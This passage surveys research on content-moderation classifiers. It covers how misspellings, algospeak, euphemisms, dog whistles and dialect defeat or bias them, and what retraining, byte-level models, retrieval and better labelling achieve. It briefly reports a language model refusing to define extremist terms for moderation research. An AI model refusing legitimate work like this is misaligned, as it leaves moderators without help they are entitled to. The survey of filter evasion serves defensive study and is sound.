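| Swapped letters | 45.6% | 3.0% |
| Masked letters | 43.9% | 2.5% |
| Similar-sounding words | 62.5% | 3.1% |
| Words in another language | 76.2% | 5.9% |
| Added harmless sentence | 12.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary messages barely changed, from 91.5% to 91.2%. But the program altered only the 20 most typical toxic words in each dataset, so the classifier may have learned those particular altered words instead of a general tolerance for misspelling. Because all 300 added messages were toxic, a classifier could also reduce its misses on this test by treating any odd spelling as a sign of abuse. A test on ordinary messages would reveal few of the resulting false positives.

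The Korean study avoids this problem because Lee and colleagues altered harmless sentences as well as toxic ones. They started with 2,294 pairs of a toxic sentence and a harmless version of it, and altered them using rules based on how Korean speakers disguise text on travel and review sites. Each altered sentence combined two to four types of change. A multilingual classifier trained on the original sentences had an F1 of 95.06 (out of 100) on unaltered text and 53.66 on altered text. When they trained it on altered sentences instead, its F1 rose to 96.30 on unaltered text and 89.57 on altered text. Small classifiers trained this way came close to or surpassed GPT-4.1 when it was given five examples.

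Kurita and colleagues found a smaller gain and a clearer drawback. Training on altered characters raised the share of altered toxic comments that their BERT classifier caught from 60.8% to 69.7%. Training on both altered characters and padding lowered its F1 on clean comments from 0.685 to 0.653. They altered words from a list of 50,000, which gave the classifier much less chance to memorise individual forms than a list of 20.

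In all three studies, the test data contained the same kinds of alteration as the training data. Kurita and colleagues cite research on machine translation in which training on artificial errors helped with similar errors but not with people's natural errors. When users adopt a new way of altering words, as persistent Roblox users did after a block, developers may have to collect examples and train again.

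### Models that use characters or bytes

Another approach is to have the model represent similar spellings with similar numbers from the start. A character-level model reads "hello" as five letters and "helllo" as six, most of them the same. A byte-level model instead reads bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text.

Kurita and colleagues built a character-level model for toxic comments. They corrupted 70% of the words in a large body of text and trained the model to predict the originals from the characters and the surrounding words. Without training on altered toxic comments, a classifier that used the model's representations caught 64.2% of toxic comments with altered characters, compared with 60.8% for BERT. But it caught fewer toxic comments padded with harmless text (81.0%, compared with 88.2% for BERT). When comments had both kinds of alteration, averaging the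 two models' scores worked better than using either model alone.

The usual objection to such models is that they require more computation, because one token becomes five characters and the model must process a much longer sequence for the same text. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) states that byte-level models consistently struggle to match the training efficiency and performance of models that use ordinary tokens.

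*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) describes a compromise between character-level and word-level processing. A small network converts the characters of each word into one embedding, a large network processes the words, and another small network converts the output back into characters. With up to 7 billion parameters, these models matched ordinary ones on standard tasks and were significantly more robust to altered input.

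Other designs keep the ordinary tokeniser and change only the embeddings. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) averages a token's usual embedding with one calculated from up to 16 of its bytes and their positions, which adds negligible overhead. In the earlier example, "helllo" would still become "hell" and "lo", but the embedding of "hell" would share some information with that of "hello" because the first four letters match. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) also calculates embeddings from bytes. It reports that typing errors disturbed a model's predictions less across 110 pairs of prompts, based on one training run of a small model (124 million parameters).

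The three recent designs are general language models, and their results come from language tasks, not from detecting harm. Words with similar spellings, such as "kill" and "kiln", can have very different meanings, so a filter with these embeddings would still need to learn the difference from context.

### Judging a text beside similar examples

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter from Meta that looks up similar texts before it classifies a new one. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives material from a searchable collection along with its input. Class-RAG's collection contains 7,050 labelled prompts, about half of them safe, each with a short explanation of its label.

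When a prompt arrives, one model converts it into an embedding, and a search program finds the two safe and two unsafe prompts in the library with the closest embeddings. The classifier, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, receives the new prompt along with these four examples and their labels and explanations. The filter uses the probability that the classifier assigns to "unsafe" as the score.

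Chen and colleagues altered test prompts in eight ways and measured the results with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a filter's precision across all thresholds. A perfect filter scores 1, while random guessing gives a score about equal to the share of harmful texts in the test, rather than the 0.5 it gives with AUC.

The first two columns of figures show how Llama 3 without the library and Class-RAG performed on CoPro, the dataset that supplied their training examples. The last column shows how Class-RAG performed on I2P++, a dataset it was not trained on, after the researchers added 1,691 examples to the library from I2P++ and one other dataset.

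| Alteration | CoPro, Llama 3 | CoPro, Class-RAG | I2P++, Class-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.791 |
| Changed capitals | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.843 |
| Inserted punctuation | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.318 |
| Inserted spaces | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.601 |
| Inserted text | 0.877 | 0.920 | 0.816 |
| Merged words | 0.905 | 0.927 | 0.815 |
| Split words | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.613 |
| Typing errors | 0.811 | 0.877 | 0.742 |
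| Similar-looking characters | 0.697 | 0.805 | 0.549 |

On CoPro, similar-looking characters and typing errors still hurt Class-RAG most, although retrieval helped most with those two. Inserted punctuation had no effect on CoPro but did the most harm on I2P++. A filter's weak points can depend on the texts as well as the alteration, and a perfect score on familiar data poorly predicts performance on unfamiliar data.

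Retrieval also depends on an embedding of the altered text, so if a misspelling shifts that embedding, the search may return less relevant examples. This may explain why the choice of embedding model mattered. When Chen and colleagues used a smaller model that Meta had trained for moderation, Class-RAG scored 0.789 on typing errors in CoPro, slightly worse than Llama 3 without any examples. Even with the better embedding model, retrieval slightly lowered the scores for merged and split words on a second CoPro test.

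The main practical gain is speed, because examples added to the library take effect within minutes to hours, while retraining usually takes days to weeks. Class-RAG's score on unaltered I2P++ prompts rose from 0.229 to 0.791 after the researchers added the 1,691 examples. However, the retrieved examples lengthen the input for every message. Retrieving eight examples instead of four raised the average score on I2P++ from 0.677 to 0.721, with most of the gain coming from the first two additional examples.

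New examples are better at making the filter stricter than at making it more lenient. To test how closely the classifier follows the examples in its library, Chen and colleagues reversed every label and removed the explanations. The classifier then changed its verdict on 99.5% of the safe prompts it had judged correctly, but on only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. They think this is because Llama 3 had already learned to recognise unsafe content during its safety training. An operator can therefore block a new misspelling quickly by adding a few unsafe examples, but may find it harder to stop the filter from flagging a harmless name by adding safe ones.

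## Slang, euphemisms and coded words

Correcting the spelling doesn't help when a normally spelled word has taken on a new meaning. Suppose the moderator of the detective-novel forum hides every post that names the butler as the murderer, and members start calling him "the kettle". A post that says "The kettle did it" now gives away the ending using only ordinary words.

### How a model learns what a word means

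A language model learns a word's meaning from the contexts in which people use it. To train BERT, a program hid words in real sentences, had the model predict them, and adjusted the model's numbers to make the correct words more likely. "Kettle" and "teapot" fit many of the same gaps, such as "She filled the ___ with hot water", so they get similar embeddings. If nearly everyone in the training text uses "kettle" for the kitchen appliance, the embedding reflects that sense.

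Older methods such as word2vec give each word one fixed embedding, so a word's common sense outweighs its coded one. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem. Suppose "kettle" is also code for "murderer", and that the kitchen sense alone would give it the embedding (0.1, 0.9) and the coded sense alone (0.9, 0.1). If 5% of its uses are coded, its embedding will be roughly the weighted average, (0.14, 0.86), which is still close to "teapot".

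BERT and later models adjust a word's embedding to its context. This separates the two senses of "kettle", but it can't supply a sense that was missing from the training text. If the code is newer than that text, or is used only on one small forum, the model may detect an odd use of "kettle" without connecting it to the butler. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues note that a human moderator can usually tell that a word is standing in for something, but may not know what.

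Developers often filter toxic text out of a model's training data so that the model won't produce it, and this removes some in-group language. De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) argue in *IYKYK* that such filtering also makes models worse at understanding extremist groups, which is a drawback if the model will be used as a filter.

### Algospeak and Aesopian language

Algospeak is coded language that social media users adopt to avoid real or imagined automated moderation. The word dates from about 2021. Well-known examples are "unalive" for "kill" or "die" and "panini" for "pandemic". In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation.

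Users often don't know which words a platform penalises. A TikTok spokeswoman has called their fears of being penalised misplaced, but some restrictions are easy to observe. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) shows a TikTok search for a sexual term that returned no results and, beside it, a post that expressed the same term in emojis.

Writers used similar disguises to get past censors long before there were filters. In the nineteenth century, the Russian satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin called his way of getting social criticism past the tsar's censors "Aesopian language", after Aesop's animal fables. Soviet writers later relied on the same technique. Human censors could look for a hidden meaning, so the text needed a convincing innocent one. Algospeak only has to get past a program, and most people who read "unalive" in a sentence will understand it at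 once.

Codes made from ordinary words can mislead people. On TikTok, "mascara" became a code in posts about sexual abuse. The actress Julia Fox, who didn't know this, left a comment that seemed unsympathetic on one such post and later apologised.

Many people use algospeak to talk about health, sexuality or grief. TikTok users have used it to support people who self-harm, and survivors of sexual violence use it to describe what happened to them. "My uncle unalived himself in March and I still can't sleep" contains a code word but breaks no sensible rule. Other groups use codes to spread harmful material. Some anti-vaccination groups on Facebook renamed themselves "dance party" or "dinner party" to avoid being flagged for misinformation. A filter that recognises a code word still has to determine whether the message is harmful, as it would with the plain word.

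### How codes spread and wear out

If the forum's moderator adds "kettle" to the word list, members can switch to "teapot" the same day. The "kettle" entry then catches few spoilers but still flags people who mention making tea, so the moderator has to remove old entries as well as add new ones.

A code also hides less as more people learn it. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Chinese-language Google Maps reviews in which customers disguised their opinions, often to keep the business and translation software from understanding a complaint. They found 184 coded expressions, of which 111 appeared only once. The most frequent appeared 102 times, but it was a playful spelling of a common grammatical word. They describe a trade-off in which funny, recognisable codes spread widely and stop concealing their meaning, while obscure ones conceal it well but reach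 few readers. A list built from frequent expressions will therefore tend to contain the codes that hide the least.

Classifiers trained on known codes also perform poorly on the codes that replace them. Firoozfar and colleagues collected 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts and trained two simple classifiers to recognise coded language. They split the posts by search keyword, so that no keyword appeared in both the training and the test data. The classifiers judged about 68% of posts correctly, compared with the 55% they would have scored by answering "not coded" every time.

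### Finding euphemisms by filling gaps

Zhu and colleagues tried to find new coded words automatically. Their method takes a large collection of posts and a list of known terms for a forbidden topic, and needs no examples of euphemisms. On the detective forum, those terms might be "butler" and "poison".

The program first finds sentences that contain a known term and replaces the term with a gap. This might produce "So the ___ killed the colonel", "The ___ hid the glass in the pantry" and "I never liked the ___". A version of BERT trained further on the forum's posts then ranks the words that could fill each gap. If none of the top five is a known term, the program discards the sentence as uninformative. It would probably discard "I never liked the ___", because "book", "film" and many other words fit just as well.

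For every word in BERT's vocabulary, the program then adds up the probabilities that BERT gives it in the remaining sentences. If *h*(*c*, *m*) is the probability of word *c* in gap *m*, the word's weight is

*w*(*c*) = Σ *h*(*c*, *m*), summed over all remaining gaps *m*.

With invented probabilities, the candidates other than the known terms might look like this:

| Candidate | "So the ___ killed the colonel" | "The ___ hid the glass in the pantry" | Weight |
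|---|---|---|---|
| maid | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| kettle | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| doctor | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

"Kettle" scores well only because the extra training included posts about a murderous kettle. "Maid" ranks higher because a maid could plausibly do the same things in the story. The ranking therefore mixes real code words with ordinary words on the same subject.

To identify what "kettle" stands for, the program collects every sentence that contains the word and blanks the word out. One classifier discards sentences unrelated to the topic, such as those about boiling water. A second chooses the known term that best fits each remaining gap. The output is the percentage of gaps for which it chose each term, such as 70% "butler" and 30% "poison". Both classifiers learn from sentences in which the program has hidden a word itself, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

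Zhu and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million Reddit posts from forums about drugs and online black markets. They also tested it on smaller collections about weapons and larger ones about sexuality. They checked the candidates against published slang lists, including one from the US Drug Enforcement Administration.

| Topic | Correct in top 10 | Correct in top 100 | Correct in top 10 without discarding sentences | Right meaning ranked first | Right meaning in top three |
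|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 50% | 36% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| Weapons | 40% | 20% | 30% | 33% | 67% |
| Sexuality | 70% | 19% | 50% | 32% | 64% |

These were the best results at the time. Word2vec got only 10% of its top ten right for drugs and sexuality, and 30% for weapons. Random guessing would have ranked the right meaning first in 3% of cases for drugs, 11% for weapons and 8% for sexuality. The reference lists were also incomplete. Zhu and colleagues examined ten highly ranked drug candidates that were not on the official list and considered only five to be real mistakes.

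Even so, a moderator using the output would have had to reject about half of the top candidates and most of the lower-ranked ones. The researchers could not measure how many euphemisms the method missed, because some on the lists never appeared in the posts or appeared only in their ordinary sense. The method can propose only single words in BERT's vocabulary, which excludes many new words. It did much worse in a preliminary test on hate speech, perhaps because people use slurs loosely and interchangeably, whereas a drug name refers to a particular drug.

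Zhu and colleagues didn't know whether anyone in their data was trying to evade moderation. On a forum for drug users, slang may be the normal vocabulary, and they remark that someone who always used drugs' formal names might seem like an undercover police officer. They also didn't test whether the method helps professional moderators.

### Dog whistles

A dog whistle is an expression with an ordinary meaning for most listeners and a second, often hateful meaning for a particular group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which most people understand as "worldly" but some antisemites use to mean "Jewish". Like Aesopian language, a dog whistle has to fool people as well as programs. If anyone objects, the speaker can claim to have intended the ordinary meaning.

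Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles and used it to test the Perspective API. They took 237 hateful sentence patterns and filled in a group's standard name, a slur for the group or a dog whistle. On average, Perspective rated the sentences with dog whistles much less toxic than those with standard names. It also rated the sentences with slurs less toxic on average than those with standard names, which suggests that it didn't recognise some slurs as references to a group.

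Perspective estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, and a reader who doesn't know the code might not find it toxic. So the lower scores may be partly accurate predictions of how most people would react, but they still count as misses for a platform that wants to protect the group under attack.

The researchers also asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, what the expressions secretly meant. It gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers when the prompt neither defined "dog whistle" nor hinted at a secret meaning, and in 54.3% when the prompt did both. It did better on expressions from mainstream politics (56.0% across all prompts) than on those from the internet (29.4%). GPT-3 may have learned many of the meanings from articles exposing them. If so, these results are weak evidence of how well it would interpret dog whistles that outsiders haven't noticed yet.

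Exposure can also make a dog whistle useless. George Bush's 1988 presidential campaign featured Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of rape and murder, in a television advertisement that critics soon denounced as racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that mentions of Horton in speeches to Congress came mainly from very conservative speakers in 1988 but quickly shifted to more liberal ones. A filter that still treated Horton's name as a racist signal would have flagged many of the people criticising the advertisement.

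Many dog whistles are more common in their ordinary sense. Some antisemites use "bankers" or "the Federal Reserve" as codes, but a filter that flagged those words would flag much of the financial news. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) used large language models to separate coded uses from ordinary ones, and collected 16,550 examples they were confident were coded. Such a collection could help train a filter to judge how a word is used. Finding dog whistles that nobody has listed is a different task, and *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) counted only five notable earlier studies of detection, three of them on Swedish.

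### Large language models on coded language

De Kock and colleagues tested large language models on words from two extremist forums, the misogynist Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. Specialists in the groups' language reviewed 3,050 candidate words from each forum and marked those that would suggest membership of the group. The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, achieved an F1 of 80.0 out of 100 on the Incels words and 64.4 on the Stormfront words.

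Part of the difference came from how the words are formed. Members of Incels build many terms from the same few word parts, so a model can recognise a new term from its parts alone. When the researchers removed words containing any of seven common parts, the best F1 for Incels fell to 71.0.

They also asked Llama 3.3 to define the terms, and experts marked its answers. For Incels, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the prompt explained only what in-group language is. This rose to 90.3% when the prompt also included full instructions, the name of the forum and ten posts containing the word. For Stormfront, the same additions raised the share to only 73.5%, possibly because its members rely more on abbreviations and symbols, whose meaning is hard to infer from a sentence. In a few cases the model refused to define a term because it was hate speech, which may suit a public chatbot but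 doesn't help a moderator.

Wan and colleagues tested five models on their Chinese reviews. They gave the models a definition of coded language and a few examples, then asked whether each review contained coded language.

| Model | Coded reviews caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 68% | 35% |
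| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 43% | 80% |

The last two are about the same size as many guard models, and they did clearly worse overall. This supports the concern that a filter can miss what the larger chatbot behind it interprets correctly.

Coded reviews are also much rarer in practice than in the dataset. Wan and colleagues found them in 19 of 5,391 restaurant reviews, or 0.35%, whereas 900 of the 7,744 reviews in the full dataset were coded. Assuming the models were tested on the full dataset, DeepSeek wrongly flagged about 3% of the ordinary reviews. With the same error rates and 0.35% of reviews coded, its precision would drop from 77% to about 8%.

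Most of the Chinese codes rely on words that sound alike. For example, some reviewers write "fried chicken" for "super" because the two sound similar in Mandarin. When Wan and colleagues asked DeepSeek to name the type of code, its F1 was 0.47 for codes that were also ordinary expressions, like "fried chicken", and 0.59 for sound-alikes that made no literal sense. Unlike nonsense, an ordinary phrase may give no sign that anything is unusual.

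Replacing the coded expressions with their plain meanings didn't always help a model understand the review. The researchers had models predict how many stars each reviewer had given, and measured the average squared error. With the plain meanings, GPT-5-mini's error fell from 0.68 to 0.55, but DeepSeek's barely changed, going from 0.80 to 0.82.

Firoozfar and colleagues tested newer models on their English posts. Some prompts described 11 ways of hiding a meaning instead of listing coded words. These included giving an existing word a new sense and describing something without naming it. The table compares results with and without these descriptions.

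| Model | Posts judged correctly | Coded phrases found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% → 84.3% | 48.3% → 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% → 83.2% | 61.8% → 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% → 82.8% | 53.4% → 58.9% |

Even with the descriptions, every model missed at least a third of the coded phrases. GPT-5.4 also marked more innocent phrases as coded, and its precision on phrases fell from 79.1% to 70.7%. Describing only some kinds of code could reduce accuracy, as all three models judged fewer posts correctly with two older, narrower sets of descriptions than with none. The full set also gave the best results on 800 of the Chinese reviews, although Firoozfar and colleagues hadn't adapted it to Chinese.

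Both studies tested for coded language, whether or not it was harmful. Flagging a disguised complaint about a restaurant counts as a success for the detector, but few platforms would have reason to remove the complaint.

### Glossaries, informants and context

Refreshing a glossary is the quickest way to keep up with new codes. Wan and colleagues started with 100 coded expressions, searched the reviews for them, checked the matches by hand, and added any new codes they found in the same reviews, repeating the process until they found no more. This method can miss a code that never appears in the same review as a known one, and people have to reject matches where an expression has its ordinary meaning. A filter that looks up examples, like Class-RAG, can use new entries without retraining. The descriptions that Firoozfar and colleagues put in their prompts should go out of date more slowly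 than a glossary, because a new code can be of a kind they already describe.

A group's members know its codes best, but they may have good reasons not to share them. Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that members of hateful groups gain nothing by exposing their own dog whistles. They also warn that a tool that decodes language could endanger people living under authoritarian governments and members of marginalised groups, who use codes for their safety. For their study of extremist forums, de Kock and colleagues got reliable knowledge without depending on members by hiring doctoral researchers in sociology who specialised in the groups. However, only one expert reviewed most of the words from each forum, and reading such material for long periods can cause psychological harm.

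Developers can also train a model on the group's own writing. De Kock and colleagues further trained a multilingual model to fill in missing words in about 9 million posts from each forum, then trained it to grade how radical a text was. This extra training raised its macro F1 on English texts from 56.4 to 60.0 (out of 100), even though the test texts came mainly from other extremist movements. The gains were smaller in French, as one would expect, since most of the posts were in English.

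Adding example posts to the prompt takes fewer resources than retraining, and it produced the large improvement in definitions on Incels. But it works only if the examples contain the coded sense. One word had both a literal and a hateful use, but all ten of its example posts used the literal sense, referring to helicopters. With only one example post, the model sometimes fitted its definition too closely to that post and did worse than with none.

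## Dialect and in-group speech mistaken for harm

A filter can recognize every word in a message and still misjudge it, because it has learned to associate a group's ordinary speech with abuse. The best-studied case is African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among Black Americans, although many don't use it and some of its speakers aren't Black. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Google's Perspective API gave the AAE sentence a toxicity score of 95% and its equivalent 6%.

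### How a labelling mistake becomes a rule

Suppose two groups each write 10,000 messages, and 5% of each group's messages are offensive. Annotators spot every offensive message. But they don't know group A's dialect well, so they wrongly mark 5% of its harmless messages as offensive, compared with 1% of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive messages | 500 | 500 |
| Harmless messages labelled offensive | 475 | 95 |
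| All messages labelled offensive | 975 (9.75%) | 595 (5.95%) |
| Share of "offensive" labels that are wrong | 49% | 16% |

The odds that a message from group A is labeled "offensive" are 0.0975/0.9025, or about 0.108. For group B they are 0.0595/0.9405, or about 0.063. Writing in group A's dialect therefore multiplies the odds of that label by about 1.7, although the two groups offend equally often.

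A classifier trained on these labels will predict them better if it treats the dialect as evidence of harm. It can detect the dialect from spelling, grammar and vocabulary, without data on who wrote each message. In a classifier that adds up weighted features to get *z*, as the last layer of Bielik Guard does, the dialect's features would together add about 0.53, the natural logarithm of 1.7. A borderline remark with *z* = −0.3 in group B's English would score 0.43, while the same remark in group A's English would score 0.56, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would flag only group A's version.

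Ordinary testing won't reveal this. The same annotators usually label the test messages, so the classifier gets credit for repeating their mistakes.

Better labels may not be enough either. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that even with perfect annotations, a model can learn and exaggerate a link between AAE and abuse if the two occur together often enough in the training data. Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw describe the same problem with single words in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). Their classifier, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

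The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the classifier's training data but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the test sample was toxic. If the training data had the same share, roughly 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic, so the word did predict toxicity. "Queer" and "homosexual" were also at least four times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, whereas "atheist" was slightly rarer in them. The classifier learned to associate toxicity with the names of groups that people insulted on Wikipedia, so it also penalised comments in which members of those groups mentioned who they were.

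### The 2019 studies of African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program trained on about 60 million tweets, their locations and US census data to learn which words were typical of different racial and ethnic groups. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection (0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35).

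They then trained a classifier on each collection. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly assigned a label to tweets that annotators had put in another category.

| Label wrongly assigned | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (first collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive" (second collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| "None" (first collection) | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| "None" (second collection) | 4.2% | 30.5% |

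The last two rows show the reverse error. Among tweets that annotators had marked as hateful, offensive or, in the second collection, spam, both classifiers were more likely to pass those in white-aligned English as normal. The first classifier's overall accuracy hid the problem because it was higher for AAE tweets (94.3%) than for white-aligned ones (87.5%). Annotators had labelled most tweets in that collection "offensive", so a classifier that often chose this label for AAE tweets usually matched their labels.

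The estimate of dialect could be wrong, so a second test used 5.4 million tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the first collection was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. This comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, which Sap, Card and colleagues acknowledge they did not check.

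In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) examined how much of the gap came from a few conspicuous words. They trained simple classifiers on five collections, including the two that Sap, Card and colleagues used, and ran them on tweets by people who wrote mostly in Black-aligned or white-aligned language. They then repeated the comparison using only tweets containing the same reclaimed word, a former slur that many African Americans use among themselves without hostility.

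| Label, and who assigned it in the training data | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio | Ratio with the reclaimed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Offensive", crowdworkers | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| "Abusive", crowdworkers | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| "Sexism", activists | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| "Sexism", researchers | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| "Harassment", researchers | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 |

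The reclaimed word was 15 times as common in Black-aligned tweets, and much of the gap disappeared when only tweets containing it were compared. Among these tweets, the classifier trained on the first collection labelled 57.8% of the Black-aligned ones "hate speech", fewer than the 64.5% of white-aligned ones. But the gap widened among tweets containing a common sexist insult, where the classifier trained on the second collection labelled Black-aligned tweets as hateful 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones, compared with 1.8 times among all tweets.

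Davidson and colleagues had no independent judgement of which tweets were abusive, so they could not rule out that the groups differed in how often they wrote abuse. This problem affects Sap, Card and colleagues' false-positive rates less, because those rates count only tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive. If those annotators were too quick to mark African American English as offensive, the true false-positive rate was probably higher than 46%.

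Researchers often collect tweets by searching for words from lists of slurs, which can add to the bias. Davidson and colleagues note that African American English (AAE) is over-represented in one collection because some of the listed words are common in AAE. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) later grouped the tweets in another collection by topic and found that some topics were both disproportionately associated with AAE and disproportionately labelled abusive.

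### Who finds a message offensive

Annotators also differ in what they consider offensive. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and then answered questions about their beliefs. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings for each post.

People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They also tended to rate AAE posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09. In the second study, more conservative annotators rated AAE posts as both more offensive and more racist. An annotator's beliefs can therefore cause both misses and false positives, though the evidence of an effect is much weaker for AAE posts than for anti-Black posts.

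The researchers had expected white annotators to rate posts in African American English (AAE) as more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. However, only 13% of the 641 participants were Black, and the first study included just five AAE posts.

They also compared the annotators' ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators low in them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot. The result suggests that averaging many people's ratings doesn't produce a neutral standard, because the average still depends on who took part.

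### Friendly insults

Some groups use insults to show affection. Linguists call this mock impoliteness, and LGBTQ people have used it among themselves to cope with hostility from others. A researcher interviewed for Leiden University's *Why a drag queen is given less exposure than a white supremacist* (2020) gave the example of drag queens who call each other "bitch" as a term of endearment.

For *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (2021), Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through a widely used toxicity-scoring service. They found that a significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists, and they argue that tools which ignore the social purpose of mock impoliteness may silence the people they are supposed to protect.

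Part of the result may come from what such services measure. Dixon and colleagues define a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. A white nationalist who writes politely may score low on rudeness while promoting racist ideas. The scores also don't show how many tweets a platform would have removed, since that depends on its threshold and rules. But an operator who used the score to measure hate would make both errors, as Twitch's AutoMod did when it held supportive messages and passed hateful ones that contained no slurs.

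### Dialect in current models

Recent tests show that language models still treat African American English (AAE) differently, although most of these tests involve tasks other than filtering. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) examines how models judge people's traits from tweets in AAE and standard American English. The models were biased against AAE when they judged tweets separately, and more biased when they directly compared tweets in the two dialects.

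*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tests systems that identify emotions in text. When texts had many AAE features, the best-performing systems wrongly detected anger and disgust more often, and wrongly detected joy less often. A filter that treats anger as a sign of hostility could therefore flag harmless AAE texts, but the study did not test harm detection.

*How AI Fails* (2025) presents a teaching tool built around toxic-bert, an open classifier, and reports a systematic bias against one dialect group. Moving the threshold changed how many messages the classifier flagged but never removed the difference between the groups. Toxic-bert is an older kind of model than today's guard models, so these results may not carry over to them.

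The most direct evidence on guard models comes from *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), which found that the smallest Qwen3Guard model flagged 52% of harmless English sentences containing reclaimed slurs. Two of the three researchers work for a moderation company, but they used a public test and an open model. The test compared languages, not dialects of English, so it doesn't show how often a guard model flags an ordinary AAE message without a reclaimed slur.

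Some gap may well remain. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research showing that AAE makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because quality and toxicity filters remove it disproportionately. It also reports that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, are about 4% less accurate on AAE-like text. A guard model built on a language model that has seen so little AAE may be more likely to misread it.

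Larger models may do better than the classifiers of 2019, since they use more context. A fair test would give a guard model matched AAE and standard English versions of both harmless and harmful messages, and measure how often it flags the harmless ones and misses the harmful ones in each dialect.

### Better labels

The simplest remedy is to tell annotators about the dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues tested this by giving 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the tweets, another also saw each tweet's estimated dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race.

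When asked whether a tweet in African American English (AAE) could offend anyone, workers given no extra information answered "yes" in 42.5% of ratings. This fell to 33.1% when they were told the dialect and 30.1% when they were told to consider race. Only the instruction about race significantly reduced how often workers said a tweet offended them personally, from 26.9% to 18.0% of ratings.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, knowing the dialect reduced the annotators' false labels for group A from 5% to about 3.9%, the same proportional drop as in the "yes" answers here. The dialect would then multiply the odds of a harmful label by about 1.5 instead of 1.7, so training on these labels would still push the classifier to penalise the dialect, though less strongly.

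Using the "offensive" label less often also doesn't necessarily make the labels more accurate. Some of the AAE tweets were probably offensive, and workers may have avoided the label because they didn't want to seem prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that mentioning race or dialect can also bring out annotators' biases. The risk seems greater when a language model does the labelling. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, naming the dialect made the bias worse for every model and trait.

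Another option is to hire annotators who speak the dialect. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who don't speak AAE are over-represented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a major source of crowdworkers. But Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues' results suggest that recruiting by race alone may change little. Some Black annotators don't use AAE, and those who do may disagree about it. The researchers therefore recommend including annotators who speak the dialect or understand that its features aren't inherently toxic.

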